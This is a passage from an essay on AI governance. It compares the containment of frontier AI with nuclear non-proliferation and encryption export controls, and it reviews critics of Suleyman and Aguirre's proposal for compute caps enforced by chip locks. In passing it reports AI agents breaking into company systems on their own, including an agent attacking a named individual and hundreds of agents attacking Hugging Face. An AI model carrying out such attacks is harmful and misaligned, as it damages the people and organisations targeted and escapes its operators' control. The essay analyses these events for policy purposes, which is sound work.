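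Secrecy explains little of this success. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They had a credible design by 1967.

The material for a nuclear weapon is much harder to get than the design. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a weapon typically needs uranium that is around 90% that isotope. Reaching that level takes an industrial plant with specialised equipment. The other route, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant to process its fuel. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. They can weigh a country's stock, compare it with the records and know how much missing material would be alarming.

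Governments built the rules for this material over several decades. In 1953, the United States launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Supplier countries began coordinating their export restrictions in 1974. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, but it also produced many of the most important parts of the later system.

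The system has sometimes failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

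Few countries built nuclear weapons, and scarce material was only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan could have afforded a bomb but relied on American protection instead. No company needed a bomb to serve its customers, so a government that gave it up did not have to fight its own industry.

### How encryption got away

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Almost no one but governments used it until the 1970s, when academics with US government funding invented public-key cryptography. This method lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line, which later made it possible to send a credit card number safely to an online shop.

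The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw the danger to its work early. As Vermeer recounts, it tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research and failed. It then warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules, which led to hearings in Congress. In 1979, the agency instead began discussing the problem openly with universities. They agreed that some research needed a national security review and that the review should have limits.

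That agreement broke down as businesses began to need encryption. For about two decades, the government classed encryption products as munitions. A company could sell strong encryption abroad only if it set aside a spare key for authorised requests.

In the 1990s, the United States usually limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. American customers could use 128-bit keys, and the same machine would need about 10^22 years to try every value of one.

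But software is easy to copy. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and people abroad were soon using it. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the export rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recover the code.

Banks, hospitals and online shops wanted strong encryption, and American software companies feared losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996, a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Free-speech lawsuits also weakened the government's position, and the government dropped most of the controls within a few years.

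Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, though motivated users could still get it, and these were probably the people who worried the NSA most. The controls also made everyone else less safe, because developers built the weak export version into common standards, and attackers could still exploit it in 2015, long after the rules had ended.

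### Training, weights and use

Four conditions explain much of why nuclear weapons were easier to contain than encryption software. A nuclear bomb needs a scarce input, inspectors have a fair chance of detecting its production, each additional bomb is expensive, and civilians have no use for one. Encryption software met none of these conditions. Which of them AI meets depends on whether a government is trying to control a model's training, its weights or its use.

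| | Scarce input | Detectability | Cost of another copy | Civilian demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Fairly good | High | None for bombs, some for reactors |
| Encryption software | None | Poor | Almost nothing | Very high |
| Training a frontier model | Advanced chips | Fairly good for large sites | High for each new model | Very high |
| Model weights | None, once they exist | Poor | Almost nothing | Very high |
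| Use of a model | Chips, which anyone can rent | Good at a host, poor on a private machine | Low | Very high |

Training an advanced AI model most resembles building a nuclear weapon. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes the vast majority of those chips. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But it would be harder to inspect than a uranium plant. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas a data centre may use the same chips to train a dangerous model and later to answer customers' questions.

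Model weights are much closer to encryption than to nuclear weapons because they are easy to copy. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three and a half hours, while a country that wants a second bomb has to produce more uranium or plutonium.

A single failure of containment is far more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. North Korea's defection from the Non-Proliferation Treaty added one nuclear power. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) warns that one defection from an AI agreement could let a dangerous model escape. Suppose ten developers have such a model, and each has a 2% chance a year of publishing its weights or having them stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten keep their weights private for five years is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

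Suleyman has not solved this problem. When he argued in 2023 against publishing the weights of future frontier models, a critic compared the idea to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He told Wiblin that the comparison was "absolutely spot on", but that people still had to discuss the problem. He was more hopeful with Axios that year, arguing that even a fully open model would run on an internet that is "quite a well-policed environment", though PGP's history gives little support to that hope.

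Control over use depends on where the model runs, since a government can cut off a hosted model like Fable 5 but not a downloaded one. Civilian demand also makes control harder, as it did with encryption. In the 1990s, export rules left foreign customers with weaker security, much as safety filters on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defenders in July.

Vermeer concludes that a system like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Vermeer also advises caution about copying the encryption controls. But the same model can resemble nuclear technology at one stage and encryption at another, because training it takes thousands of scarce chips, while a thief can copy the trained model onto a hard drive.

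For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists everywhere voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. Professional norms work best in a small community whose members need one another's approval, and the anonymous owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not belong to one.

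### The critics of the programme

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find much of Suleyman's warning compelling but many of his remedies naive. In *AI's Wave* (2024), they object especially to the idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. NASA had a clear goal and could tell whether it had succeeded, but people disagree about what safe AI would be, and an international programme would have to satisfy competing countries.

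They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. They ask whether Suleyman's faith in his own programme is an example of the "pessimism aversion", or reluctance to face bad news, that he accuses others of. NDU Press (2025) objects that the book focuses on the nation-state, although no state can contain Chinese or American advances alone if almost anyone can eventually use them.

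Worley goes further in the Air University review, arguing that Suleyman overstates the threat itself. Worley thinks the book dwells on the worst cases and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. The review calls most or all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would require, but still considers them a useful starting point for discussion.

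Worley's 2024 criticism of the threat has held up only in part. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems on their own, but the catastrophe central to Suleyman's argument, in which a small group uses AI to kill on a huge scale, has not happened.

Several remedies have proved more attainable than Worley expected. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and California and the EU have passed laws on frontier models. It is unclear whether these steps amount to containment, and no containment treaty binds China and the United States. Nuclear history suggests that the standard should not be perfection. Imperfect controls left the world with nine nuclear powers, which is still much better than the 25 that Kennedy feared.

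### A cap on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would rely much less on developers' judgement. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people could not control a superintelligent AI whatever procedures they followed. He uses Ashby's law, which explains why a manager with two buttons cannot control a fleet of trucks. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Aguirre concludes that governments should prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

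He proposes capping each AI model at 10^27 computing operations in total, which was more than any model had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also cap the speed of any AI system at 10^20 operations a second, which by his figures is the output of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers would have to report their computing at much lower levels, starting at 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

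The chips themselves would help enforce the limits, much as a stolen phone can lock itself. Each chip could hold a secret cryptographic key and connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of work unless it received fresh permission.

Timing a chip's replies could show roughly where it is. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that returns a signed message within that time must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the computer that requested it.

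Such a limit is easier to verify than a safety policy, because inspectors can count operations but cannot measure the probability that a model will escape. It also does not depend on someone noticing strange behaviour and deciding whether it is serious. A chip that needs regular permission could stop even a model whose weights are already public, although only on hardware with the lock. Aguirre's plan still includes procedures, such as licences and safety cases, and adds strict liability for the most dangerous systems, but the caps are meant to hold if those fail.

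The main weakness is that computing power is a crude measure of danger, as Aguirre acknowledges. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai trained GLM-4.7 with less than a two-hundredth of the training cap. The speed cap might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because even if each of the 700 agents had used eight H100 chips of its own, together they would have reached only about 6% of that cap. The training cap might have blocked the research model behind most of the attack, but only if OpenAI had used more than 10^27 operations to build it. Aguirre aims the caps at superintelligence and concedes that, unless they are quite low, they would probably not prevent AI capable of serious disruption.

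Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that also held for frontier models, after five years developers could do with 10^27 operations what had once taken almost 10^29. To keep the limit as strict, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10^25, the EU's current threshold for systemic risk. Many ordinary commercial models might then exceed the cap.

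Cheaper hardware creates a different problem, because the rules would reach ever smaller companies, and perhaps eventually single chips. Aguirre cites an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a $5 million cluster would cost about $840,000 after five years. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and admits that the scheme would look much like nationalising computing power.

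Whoever grants the permissions could abuse that power. A government that controlled the signal could switch off a hospital's AI system as abruptly as the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, and this time the hospital could not protect itself by downloading the weights. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several parties so that no single party controls the switch. This would make abuse harder, but it would also make an emergency stop harder to agree on.

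Finally, the United States and China would both have to decide that they did not want superintelligence, and then trust the checks on each other. Aguirre thinks verification is feasible because so few companies make the hardware. But a cap lasts only as long as the parties want it. For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, and on November 6 Suleyman announced a new team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence.
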